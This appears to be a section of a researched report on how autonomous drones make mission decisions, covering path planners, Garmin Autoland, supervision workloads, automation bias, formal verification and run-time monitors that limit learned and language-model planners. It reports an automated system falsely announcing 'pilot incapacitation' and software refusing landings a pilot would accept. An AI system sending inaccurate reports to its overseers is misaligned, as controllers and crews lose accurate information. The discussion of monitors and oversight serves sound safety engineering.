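g = 0.5t + 0.25h + 0.25n,

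where t is the usual density of air traffic at that point, h is the closeness to a helicopter corridor and n is the closeness to a no-fly zone. Each runs from 0 to 1, and n is 1 anywhere inside a zone. Twenty seconds in a no-fly zone with no traffic or corridor nearby therefore cost 5, the same as ten seconds in the busiest traffic away from any corridor or zone. The planner can enter a no-fly zone if the alternatives cost more.

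This flexibility could save the town, but the costs would not reflect the danger at the motorway. The traffic densities come from flights recorded on one afternoon and evening in January 2025, so they would not include helicopters that arrived a few minutes ago. All no-fly zones also have the same weight, whatever the reason for the closure.

The planner also counts airspace risk only up to the start of the final approach, one nautical mile from the runway. The meadow is 400 metres inside the zone, so on a straight approach from outside, the planner would not count any of the breach. If the final approach itself begins in risky airspace, the planner gradually gives the risk less weight during the descent and ignores it for the last 1,000 feet above that point. Tekaslan and Atkins do this to help the software find a path quickly, and they expect an airport to stop other traffic for an aircraft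 in distress, but nobody would have stopped the rescue helicopters.

The team simulated 1,000 engine failures and compared the planner with a simpler method that joins turns and straight lines. When only airspace risk counted, both methods found a path in 975 cases, and their risks differed noticeably in 716. The planner had the lower risk in 621 of those. Its average exposure equaled 3.9 seconds in the highest-risk airspace, compared with 8.1 seconds for the simpler method.

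Planning speed also matters because a gliding aircraft loses height while it waits for a plan. On a laptop, the new planner took an average of 2.9 seconds when it could use its first-choice landing site. For landings at first-choice sites where the two methods clearly differed, the new planner found the safer path within three seconds 62% of the time. The simpler method always took well under a second, so Tekaslan and Atkins keep it as a fallback.

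Including people on the ground made the results less clear. The new planner still had lower airspace risk in 645 cases and higher risk in only 78. For ground risk, however, it did better in 559 cases and worse in 367. In one simulated emergency near Joint Base Andrews, it stayed away from other aircraft by flying over more densely populated areas:

| Path | Airspace risk (seconds) | Ground risk (seconds) | Combined score |
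|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 0.32 | 148 | 14.0 |
| Simpler method | 5.6 | 27.6 | 7.6 |

The combined score gives a second of airspace risk almost ten times the weight of a second of ground risk, and the simpler path still has the lower score. The aircraft would fly that path in a fully automatic mode, but in a semi-automatic mode it would show both paths to the pilot or to operators on the ground.

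Tekaslan and Atkins based the ratio of about ten to one on the average levels of traffic and population in the area, to put the two risks on a similar scale. It does not measure how many people a collision or a crash would kill. Such a ratio is reasonable for comparing two algorithms, but the aviation authority should at least approve it before a planner uses it to weigh the risk to helicopter crews against the risk to a town.

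### The first emergency landing by Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, an automatic system designed to land small crewed aircraft whose pilots can no longer fly, has already chosen an airport and landed there in a real emergency. A pilot or passenger can activate it with a button, and it can also engage by itself. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine Beechcraft with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, on 20 December 2025. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there, announced its approach by radio, landed and stopped.

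The FAA confirmed that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the landing system had been activated (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). Garmin called the landing the first start-to-finish use of Autoland in an actual emergency. The system chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, terrain and runway suitability.

Neither pilot was incapacitated. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said they were ready to take back manual control but left the system on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)". Apparently, the pilots could either take over the whole flight or leave all of it to the system, but could not keep the automatic landing and choose a different airport.

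Buffalo River Aviation cited section 91.3 as the pilots' authority for leaving the system engaged. The landing is therefore evidence that a machine can choose a suitable airport and reach it in difficult conditions, but it sets no precedent for a machine that departs from a rule on its own authority. The two pilots accepted the system's choice, could have stopped it, and would have had to write any report.

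The radio messages worked in that a controller cleared the aircraft to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. But the system kept announcing "pilot incapacitation", which was untrue. The false report did no harm at an airport that was going to clear the runway anyway. A helicopter crew deciding whether to leave an injured motorist because a drone is coming would need more accurate information.

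Garmin (2026) announced in October that more than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland. At that point, the system had only one recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Autoland would not have helped the cargo drone either, because according to ABC News it does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems or has run out of fuel.

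## Whether a person can decide well and in time

The two pilots who let Autoland finish its landing were aboard the only aircraft they had to think about, while a remote pilot may be responsible for thirty aircraft she cannot see. To decide well whether one of them should change its mission, she needs a working link to it, accurate information about the situation, enough time, and real freedom to refuse what the software proposes.

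The link has to last longer than it takes to send a command. Casale, Silva and colleagues, in *A Method for Eliciting Safety Requirements for Military Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, interviewed 11 people who had operated, maintained, engineered or certified drones. When an authority urgently wants a drone somewhere else, operators typically redirect it first, and only then study the terrain and look for emergency landing sites. If the link fails before they finish, the drone may hit a hillside while flying its return-home routine.

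An operator needs a lot of information to have an accurate picture of the situation. *Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists 135 items, in 15 groups, that a naval crew would need to know to supervise several uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the water and below it. The crew would need seven of those groups at all times, including positions, schedules and radio coverage. Real displays can provide too little information. Some of the people Casale and colleagues interviewed use systems that raise an alarm when satellite navigation fails but never show the signal getting weaker, so the operator can't see the problem coming.

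A pilot is free to refuse the software's proposal only if the drone can still reach an alternative and she has some way to check the software's claims. If the drone has just enough energy left to reach destination C, a pilot who presses "accept" has not really chosen C. Her time to decide depends partly on the aircraft and partly on how many other aircraft need her attention.

### Thirty aircraft and one supervisor

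Suppose that each of thirty aircraft needs one decision an hour and that each decision takes two minutes. The decisions then fill the whole hour and leave no time to watch the aircraft. Even this works only if the requests arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the pilot turns to a request is

W = ρs / 2(1 − ρ),

where s is the length of a decision and ρ is the share of her time that decisions take up. With 15 aircraft, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is one minute. With 24 aircraft it is four minutes, and with 27 it is nine. With 30, the queue tends to keep growing for as long as her shift lasts.

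A storm is worse because all thirty aircraft request a decision at once. She starts on the first request immediately, but at two minutes per decision, the last waits 29 × 2 = 58 minutes before she gets to it. A drone that can circle for only ten minutes gets an answer in time only if its request is among the first five.

US approvals now range from four to fifty aircraft per pilot. By March 2026, the FAA had allowed 14 public bodies, mostly police forces, to have one pilot operate up to four Skydio drones, according to DroneXL (2026). The Las Vegas police were the first, in September 2025, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026). The security drone maker Sunflower Labs (2026) has a waiver for six. A pilot at the delivery company Flytrex watches up to ten at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article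 in MIT Technology Review. The inspection company Percepto received a waiver for thirty in 2023, according to *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (The Droning Company, 2023). The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows fifty for Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company.

The last column below applies the two-minute decision to each of these fleets:

| Company | Aircraft per pilot | Wait for the last aircraft if all ask at once |
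|---|---|---|
| Skydio | 4 | 6 minutes |
| Sunflower Labs | 6 | 10 minutes |
| Flytrex | 10 | 18 minutes |
| Percepto | 30 | 58 minutes |
| Wing | 50 | 98 minutes |

The larger approvals set how many aircraft one pilot may oversee, so they don't show that one person can make fifty mission decisions at once. Wing's waiver ran from May to August 2025 and applied only in areas closed to everyone not taking part. The drones had to follow preplanned routes inside a geofence. Each needed its own flight termination system, and the control station had to raise alarms and start emergency actions automatically. These conditions left the pilot few decisions to make. Wing also has approval in Australia for one pilot to oversee up to fifty drones, and it covers deliveries in greater Melbourne. Those deliveries are closer to the flight from A to B, although Wing describes them as highly automated too.

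Skydio's software shortens the queue by letting the pilot make one decision for several aircraft. If a low-flying helicopter appears, the pilot can order all four drones to pause, descend or return with a single command. The same command could bring thirty drones out of a storm in seconds, but it would send back a drone carrying insulin along with one carrying shoes.

### Approval, veto and notice

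The queue also depends on what the software may do while it waits. Suppose the drone on its way to B works out that it should divert to C. The operator can choose among these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the drone does | If the pilot does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Proposes C and circles until she agrees | It circles until its fixed fallback takes effect |
| Veto within a time limit | Announces that it will turn towards C in three minutes | It turns towards C |
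| Notice afterwards | Turns towards C and reports the change | It has already turned |

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, by Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, describes similar choices for drones that search a river for a drowning person. A drone with little autonomy asks for confirmation before it follows a possible victim. A drone with more autonomy starts following while it asks. If it is wrong, the rescuers can call it back and lose a little search time. But if it also dropped its only flotation device without waiting for an answer, and the supposed victim was a floating log, the mistake could not be undone.

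Casale and colleagues propose combining two arrangements for a low battery, each with its own threshold. At the first threshold, the system advises the operator to bring the drone home but lets her continue the mission for a short time, so she has time to think. At the second, the drone goes to an emergency landing without her approval, which limits the damage if she hasn't responded.

The arrangements differ most when the pilot is overloaded. Suppose thirty drones propose new plans at once. Each can circle for ten minutes while it waits for approval or a veto, and the pilot can examine only five proposals in that time. Under approval, the other 25 drones run out of time and carry out the fixed fallbacks in the contingency table, ten minutes late. Under veto, those 25 carry out their software's proposals, and if one proposal in ten is bad, two or three drones will fly a bad plan that nobody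 has looked at. Under notice, all thirty act immediately and save the energy they would have spent circling, but the pilot can only try to correct the bad plans afterwards.

In a storm, the choice between approval and veto mainly determines what happens to the drones the pilot doesn't get to review. Approval is better if the fallbacks are safer than the software's proposals, but veto is better if the fallbacks would needlessly give up many deliveries. This comparison is only arithmetic and assumes that the pilot catches every bad proposal she examines.

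Agrawal and colleagues want people to be able to raise or lower a drone's autonomy during a mission. For example, an operator might revoke some of the drone's permissions in weather that its image recognition wasn't suitably trained for. This makes sense for a single drone, but with a large fleet it would add requests for approval in the weather when the queue is already longest. The fleet operator therefore needs enough staff for bad weather or has to keep some drones on the ground.

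### How readily people accept the machine's account

The pilot can refuse a bad proposal only if she recognises it as bad. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied whether explanations help people who supervise several search drones. In an early version of their display, when a drone changed its behaviour, a box showed its action, the reasons for it and the resulting changes in the drone's flight. They showed recordings to 26 students who knew about drones, and 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

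The researchers shortened the explanations and tried again with 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience, including developers and pilots. Each worker watched one of five videos, about 90 seconds long, and the experts watched all five. After the drone gave its explanation, the researchers paused the video and asked viewers what was happening. In some videos the drone made an error, such as mistaking an object on the ground for a person or reporting mist in clear air.

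Two of the videos each showed one drone finding a person while another wrongly reported mist. With minimal explanations, 64% of the workers understood both events and the drones' responses, but with detailed explanations only 48% did. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that a display should give only the information needed for an immediate decision. The advice is plausible, but the 78 workers were spread over five videos, so the difference amounts to a few people and could easily be chance.

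The results on over-reliance are more worrying. People who supervise machines tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could see evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. When a drone falsely reported finding a person, five of the seven experts believed it. In the video with a real person, a false report of mist and minimal explanations, all seven experts confirmed the person, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong. Among the online workers, 81% to 83% checked the camera picture, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% looked at both pictures when there were two.

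Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because nobody watched the same events without some form of explanation. Some viewers may have been unable to check what they were told. Ten comments about the video with the imaginary person mentioned difficulty recognising objects in the camera picture. The participants were watching recordings, so they could not zoom in, ask for another view or order the drone to go back.

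The experts did better when a drone asked for help. It reported that its command to return had failed and that it needed a person to take control, while an icon blinked on the screen. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. A request for help alerts the supervisor to a problem, whereas a confident false report gives her no reason to look. The researchers therefore recommend that when a drone is unsure, the display should encourage the supervisor to inspect the evidence and not just show a confidence score. This doesn't help when the software is confident but wrong.

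If the pilot in the storm accepted bad proposals as often as the experts accepted the imaginary person, she would catch two in seven. She examines five proposals per storm, and on average one is bad every two storms, so she would stop about one bad plan every seven storms. This is only a rough illustration of over-reliance, because seven people watching one video are far too few to give a reliable rate. An operator that counts on the pilot's veto as a safety measure should know how often its own pilots catch bad proposals, which it could measure in a simulator by mixing bad proposals in with good ones.

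The way the operator sets up the choice also affects the pilot's decision. Under a veto, she accepts the software's plan by doing nothing and has to act only to refuse it. If she stops a diversion and the drone crashes, she will have to explain why she overruled the software, while nobody may ask about a diversion she let through. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list the shift of moral responsibility to the machine as a known problem with such systems. One remedy is to show the pilot the options and the forecast before the software's preferred plan, so that she forms her own view first. But this takes time, and if each decision takes an extra minute, the thirtieth drone in a queue waits almost half an hour longer.

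### The San Francisco power cut

Requests for human confirmation have already piled up in a fleet of driverless cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars froze mid-ride and blocked traffic, Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes part of the congestion to delayed responses to its cars' requests for confirmation. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and it said they had worked in smaller power cuts.

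The company had little to gain from admitting that its own safety check had slowed the cars, though it has an interest in how people see the event and also blamed the scale of the power cut for the gridlock. It did not say how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited, so the case confirms that such a bottleneck can form but doesn't show how large a fleet or how sharp a rise in requests would cause one.

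In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). They supported more than 400,000 rides a week, an average of less than two minutes of staff time per ride. That can be plenty when most rides need no help and the requests are unrelated, but it is too little when one event causes a large share of the fleet to need help at the same time.

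The surge in requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, the company said at a later city hearing, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. A drone pilot would face a similar delay as a caller, because she needs to call the police to decide about the motorway, and their lines will be busy in a large emergency. A decision that takes two minutes on a quiet day may take ten in a storm, which would increase the thirtieth drone's wait from 58 minutes to almost five hours.

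Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This change lets the software act with less human approval. During the power cut itself, people made the larger decision to stop the service. City officials asked residents to stay off the roads, and Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park. That one decision covered the whole fleet, much like Skydio's command to all drones at once.

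A car can stop while it waits for an answer, even if it blocks a junction, but a circling drone uses up the energy it needs to reach alternative landing sites. The bottleneck would therefore be more dangerous in the air, unless each drone has a safe fallback that doesn't need an answer.

Hurried answers are a risk too. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance for their driverless vehicles. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice from a person, but Markey's office reported that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The inquiry also found that the delay between vehicle and assistant varied between companies, with each apparently deciding for itself how much delay was safe. An assistant looking at a picture that is a few seconds old may approve a manoeuvre that is no longer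 safe.

### What people add, and when they can add it

Supporters of human decisions can reply that people notice things no designer foresaw. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, reject the idea that human operators merely follow procedures. Following a procedure in practice takes interpretation and judgement, and some safety researchers believe that complex systems stay safe only because people improvise. On that view, removing the pilot also removes a safety measure that nobody had written down.

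Alexander and colleagues' claim that no computer can interpret written instructions is out of date, because they wrote before language models could do so. But a pilot can still know facts that the software lacks and that better reasoning on board would not supply. She may hear from a colleague that the clinic has moved its drop zone, or recognise that a road marked "closed" on the map is where the rescue helicopters are refuelling.

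The Flytrex pilot described one such intervention, in which the wind suddenly picked up seconds after a drone took off and he brought it back safely. This shows that a person overseeing up to ten drones can act quickly, but it is weak evidence of human foresight, because a designer can easily anticipate wind and set a threshold for it. A better test would be to record every intervention and check afterwards whether the software would have done the same.

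People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them. Alexander and colleagues call this the "control-room problem", after nuclear and chemical plants where operators lose concentration during long quiet periods and then must suddenly intervene without the understanding or practice they need. They expect it to affect drone supervisors more than conventional pilots or air traffic controllers, whose work keeps them busy. When thirty drones need frequent decisions, their supervisor has no time to think. More automation shortens the queue of decisions, but it also worsens the control-room problem, because a supervisor who is rarely needed may not be ready when a drone does need a decision.

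A pilot can also often prepare a decision before it becomes urgent. If the forecast at ten o'clock shows a storm arriving at eleven, she can use the hour to give each drone an instruction such as "If the wind exceeds your limit, take the medicines back to A, where a van can collect them." The drone can then carry out her decision even if the link has failed. With thirty drones, giving these instructions would take the whole hour, leaving no time for routine requests. With fifteen, the instructions would take 30 minutes and the routine requests another 30, so she would have just enough time for both. She could handle more drones by writing one instruction for all shopping deliveries and saving her attention for the medical ones.

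When preparation is impossible, the order in which she answers requests matters. Suppose one drone can safely wait three minutes and another twenty, and the request from the second arrives first. If she answers in order of arrival, she finishes with the more urgent drone after four minutes, which is too late. Starting with that drone would let her answer both in time. Massie and colleagues' list includes the time each alarm began and the possible consequences of delaying a response. A drone display could sort requests by how long each aircraft can safely wait.

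Many events that affect a whole fleet, such as storms, come with some warning, and many sudden ones, such as a motorway accident, affect only the few drones nearby. In both cases, a pilot with a moderate number of drones has a fair chance of deciding in time. The power cut in San Francisco, however, came suddenly and affected hundreds of junctions. A regional failure of satellite navigation or of the traffic service could affect drones in the same way. No realistic number of pilots could then respond to every aircraft, so each drone would need a plan that someone had approved beforehand.

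## Whether a machine's mission decisions can be checked in advance

The operator and the aviation authority need to know what the drone will do before they approve a plan for when no pilot can respond. If the plan is a contingency table with five rows, they can read it and test each row. But if the drone weighs its goals or writes its own plans, they need other evidence, because nobody can list every situation in advance.

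Flight tests can't provide enough evidence about the rarest and worst failures. *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) explains that crewed aviation accepts a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours, and that most people expect similar principles for large uncrewed aircraft. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 3,400 years for a hundred drones flying day and night. A drone that can come down in an empty field may face a looser limit, but tests still cover only a sample of what its software might do.

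### Proving that software follows its rules

Formal verification aims for a proof instead of a sample. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have applied it to an agent, the part of the software that decides what the aircraft should do while a conventional autopilot steers. The agent has goals, a list of plans, and beliefs, which record what sensors and messages indicate about the world. Each plan names an event, the beliefs under which the plan applies, and an action. A small set for the motorway might look like this:

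| Event | Belief required | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Drone is 5 km from the motorway | The zone is open | Continue to B |
| Drone is 5 km from the motorway | The zone is closed, and there is enough energy to wait | Circle |
| Drone is 5 km from the motorway | The zone is closed, and there is too little energy to wait | Divert to C |

The operator wants the drone to stay out of any zone it believes is closed. In temporal logic, this requirement is written G (believes the zone is closed ⇒ not entering it). A model checker tries closures and weather changes at every possible moment and flags any sequence of events that breaks the requirement.

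The checker would flag a fault here. If the notice of closure arrives when the drone is 3 kilometres from the motorway, the program has no plan for responding to it, so the drone flies into the zone even though it has recorded the closure. The programmer can add a plan that makes the drone turn round when a zone ahead closes, and then run the checker again. A few test flights could easily miss this fault, because it appears only if the notice arrives during a period of about a minute.

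The number of possible histories grows quickly. Ten decision points, with three yes-or-no beliefs that can change between them, give 8¹⁰ histories, or more than a billion. But if the agent's next choice depends only on its current decision point and beliefs, the checker needs to examine only 80 situations. With twenty beliefs, that number would exceed ten million, so it helps to keep the decision-making part small and separate from the rest of the software.

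Standard model checking examines a model of the software, which may differ from the program that flies. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes checking every execution of the program itself instead, which is usually much slower. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a tool of this type, Agent Java PathFinder. It checks the code the agent will run before the mission starts, so it doesn't slow the agent down in operation.

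Researchers have also used the method on the UK rules of the air. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites a study that encoded these rules and verified that an agent always obeyed them. However, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that the rules run to some 15,000 words, that some passages can be read in several ways, and that formalising all the rules would be impractical. For example, before software can apply a rule about aircraft approaching head-on, someone has to decide at what angle and distance it starts to apply. A proof therefore covers only the rules that the researchers selected, as they interpreted them. Patchett and colleagues claim only that the agent's decisions match a pilot's "at a basic level".

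The people who care most about a property may be unable to read the formula that states it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can check them against the system's requirements. A clinic awaiting a delivery could then notice that the engineers had proved "the drone eventually believes it has reached B", which would be true even if the drone arrived too late.

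### Correct choices from wrong beliefs

Like the proofs about Ethan, the agent that ranks rule breaches, these proofs cover the agent's choices but not whether its beliefs are true. Suppose the link fails at 10:50 and the authority closes the airspace at 10:53. The agent still believes the airspace is open, so it flies in at 11:00 and still satisfies the property.

The programmer could require a stronger property, that the drone never crosses the motorway unless its records show a clearance received within the last five minutes. A missing message would then stop the drone from crossing. But the drone could still cross without a valid clearance if the authority closed the zone a minute after giving clearance, or if a wrong clock made an old clearance look recent.

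Probabilistic model checking accounts for some of this uncertainty by calculating how likely a bad event is, rather than whether it can happen. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) models a drone this way, including the agent's choices, and takes the numbers for each action from small simulations.

Suppose the authority closes the zone on one flight in 100, the notice fails to reach the drone in one in 50 of those cases, and the drone's sensors then miss the helicopters one time in ten. The chance of flying into the rescue operation is then one in 50,000 per flight. If the sensors miss the helicopters half the time, it is one in 10,000. The checker does the arithmetic correctly in both cases, so the accuracy of its answer depends on how well someone measured the sensors' miss rate. Multiplying the three numbers also assumes that the faults are unrelated, but an electrical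 failure might disable the radio and the sensors together.

Patchett and colleagues would therefore follow the proof with simulations. Engineers would connect the verified agent to a simple model of the aircraft and run it through many combinations of weather, traffic and sensor performance to find the conditions in which it performs poorly. They would then use more detailed models to refine the limits of safe operation. The team doubts that an authority would ever certify an aircraft on simulated evidence, but test pilots could use the results to decide which conditions to focus on.

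### Seventy-nine helicopter landings

Before landing in an unprepared field, a US Navy helicopter pilot checks the field's size, slope and elevation, the wind, the escape route and the available engine power. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) turns this checklist into a formal specification of the conditions within which a machine may decide for itself where to land. At the edge of those conditions, the machine would have to return to behaviour that officials already know.

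In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (2020), Costello, Jewell and Xu then examined how a real system performed this task. Aurora Flight Sciences built the system for the Office of Naval Research and installed it in a UH-1, a helicopter large enough to carry passengers. The software scanned the ground with a laser, chose a landing spot and landed the helicopter while a safety pilot on board watched. The paper analyses the 21 flights, made between December 2017 and May 2018, as if they had been an official test programme.

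The first six flights, in Virginia, followed a script. The helicopter made 33 automatic landings without a safety problem. When the test team drove a golf cart into the landing zone during an approach, the software broke off the landing and flew its escape route. The system passed this stage by the standards Costello and colleagues set.

The other 15 flights took place in the Californian desert. The first five prepared the system for the new surroundings, and the last ten supported a Marine exercise in which the Marines chose the landing zones. The system made 46 automatic landings in the desert, including one in a dust cloud that hid the ground from the pilot. But on one flight, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice. The software treated the bags as obstacles and picked another spot, so the safety pilot took over and landed at the marked one to refuel.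 On another flight, the Marines needed water, but the software could not find an acceptable spot among the vegetation, so the pilot again landed by hand.

The software rejected any spot close to an object about 28 centimetres high, but a trained pilot would have known that the rotor's downdraught would blow many of the desert plants away. The contract also required far more clear space than the helicopter needed. Costello and colleagues presented the results to senior officers who certify helicopter pilots. The officers agreed unanimously that the system could not make the decisions now reserved for qualified pilots. The analysis concludes that the Navy would not have cleared the system for this task.

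None of the software's choices would have been unsafe. It failed by refusing landings a pilot would have made, and by stopping its search at the first acceptable spot even if a better one lay nearby. These failures are a stronger argument for human judgement in completing missions than in avoiding accidents. However, 79 landings are too few to rule out an unsafe choice on nearly 4% of landings.

Aurora designed the system as a demonstration, and the same test pilot judged every flight. One of the three researchers works for Aurora, which makes the unfavourable verdict more credible. But the flights took place more than eight years ago, and newer image-recognition software would probably have less trouble with sandbags and shrubs. Later flights have mostly tested other abilities. Garmin Autoland has since landed a crewed aircraft in an emergency, but at an airport where a controller had cleared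 other traffic. In 2026 language models controlled small quadcopters in flight, but only inside nets.

### What the drone must never do

Nobody could have written a requirement for every shrub in California. Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, propose that designers also specify what a system must not do under any conditions. They call these "negative requirements". Their examples include entering restricted areas, and they would also make a vehicle abort its mission when its sensors degrade. The thesis concerns undersea vehicles, which are often out of contact with their operators, but the idea carries over to a cargo drone:

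| The drone must never | Reason | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Enter closed airspace | It could hit another aircraft | Position and an up-to-date map |
| Release cargo with people in the drop zone | It could injure them | Whether anyone is there |
| Continue its mission after losing track of its position | It could stray over a town | The likely error in its position |
| Stop its engine in the air, except to end the flight deliberately | It could crash anywhere | Whether it is airborne and why it received the command |

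Fasano and Silva want every prohibition to cite a specific hazard, law or policy, so that people can later tell why it exists. Separate software would enforce the prohibitions while the mission software pursued the goals. Ideally, a different contractor or an independent authority would develop or certify the enforcement software, because a team paid to complete missions has a reason to loosen the limits. Developers would have to retest the mission software against the same prohibitions whenever they retrained or changed it.

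This would make updates easier to approve, because the authority could concentrate on a short, stable list. But a drone that never takes off satisfies all four prohibitions, so the operator still needs ordinary requirements for delivering the medicines. "Under any conditions" can also be too strong. If the engine fails beside the closed zone, the drone has to choose between entering it and coming down on the town, and absolute prohibitions can't settle that choice. Fasano and Silva have not tested their design, which is a proposal for managing such projects.

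### A monitor below the planner

Software can enforce prohibitions during a flight regardless of how the planner works, an approach aviation engineers call run-time assurance. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) explains that a simple monitor with predictable behaviour limits a complicated function that engineers cannot fully verify. The same monitor can check commands from a contingency table, from the SRMP engine that ranks actions by an operator's preferences, or from a language model. It blocks any command that would take the aircraft across the closed zone.

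Blocking the command is not enough for an aircraft that is already flying towards the zone. The relevant ASTM standard therefore has the monitor hand control to a recovery function, such as a turn into a holding pattern. The monitor also has to act early enough. If the drone is flying straight at the boundary, it must start the recovery at a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / (g tan φ),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the turn begins, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the angle at which the drone banks. At 40 metres per second, with a five-second delay and a bank of 30 degrees, d is about 480 metres. A tailwind would increase it. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the boundary would detect the breach but could not prevent it.

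Such a calculation has only a few inputs, so engineers can test or prove it much more thoroughly than a planner. But the inputs can still be wrong. If the monitor and the planner use the same outdated map, both will accept the motorway crossing. A separate source of position and airspace data would make the monitor more useful, though the drone would have to carry more equipment.

### Policies learned in simulation

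The monitor matters most when nobody can read the planner's rules. In 2024, Alvarez and colleagues used reinforcement learning for their battery-powered aircraft over a city. In this method, software tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn more points. The software earned 1 point for reaching the planned destination and usually half a point for reaching another landing site, and it lost 2 points for running out of energy. Further penalties covered hazards and the people below.

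With the full range of battery charges, these shares of aircraft reached a landing site:

| Method | Reached a landing site |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, better version | 95.2% |
| Learned policy, other version | 91.6% |
| Fixed rules | 76.1% |
| No intervention | 46.2% |

Most of the advantage came from avoiding an area where aircraft could lose control. About 22% of the aircraft that followed the fixed rules lost control, compared with fewer than 0.1% under the better of the learned policies. But Alvarez and colleagues placed this area so that most of the normal traffic would cross it, and they compared the policies with only one set of rules. They planned to give those rules better risk estimates in later work.

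Training took 798 million simulated flights. When the researchers introduced the dangerous area, the software lost some of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They gave it a larger memory of past flights to practise on, and saved a new version only if it scored better than the last. Even then, some routes had odd turns that might make them unsuitable for real operations. Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show a learned policy is safe enough for a critical task.

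The points also contain a judgement about deliveries. Leaving aside the other penalties, an aircraft that can either continue or divert safely should continue only if

p − 2(1 − p) > 0.5,

where p is its chance of arriving. It should therefore divert whenever p is below about 83%, whether it carries insulin or shoes. An operator can read this threshold from three numbers in the training program, but would have trouble finding it in the trained network.

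The rules for approving such software are still incomplete. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the first aviation standard for assuring machine learning was a draft in November 2026. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, and only if the software does not change in service. It would not cover policies trained by trial and error in a simulator.

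### Language models as planners

A language model can turn an ordinary request into a flight plan without special training. A cautious design uses the model only to understand the request. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model extracts the places and conditions from a conversation with the pilot, and conventional algorithms plan the route. The system successfully planned more than 97% of missions between 2,000 pairs of US airports, in under three seconds each. Yuan and colleagues consider current models too limited for safety-critical flight decisions, but they set out five levels by which a model could take over route planning, then path planning, and eventually the whole flight.

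In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a single call to a language model produces the complete mission plan, made up of the model's reasoning and an ordered list of commands such as "take off to 5 metres" and "move forward 3 metres". Ordinary software then carries out the commands one at a time. The system calls the model again only if a command fails, and it limits how often the model may replan. Many other systems call the model after every step, which takes longer and creates more chances for a bad command.

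A separate layer checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. If a command sets an altitude outside the permitted range, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted altitude. If a command would take the drone outside a boundary around its take-off point, the layer cancels the command and reports the failure so that the model can try another plan. Because these checks use only geometry, engineers can verify them without knowing anything about the model.

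Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in simulation, including eight that asked for something unsafe. They describe types of behaviour but give no success rates. The system was most reliable when the instruction contained exact distances or positions, and less reliable when it had to find an object with its camera. In missions with several steps, one unnoticed failure could ruin the rest of the mission.

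Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes the world stays as it was when the model made the plan. This is a problem for the flight from A to B. If the model plans the flight at 10:30 and the authority closes the airspace at 10:53, no command fails, so the system does not replan. A boundary around A would not include the new closure either. The operator would have to feed closures into the checking layer and make each one trigger a new plan.

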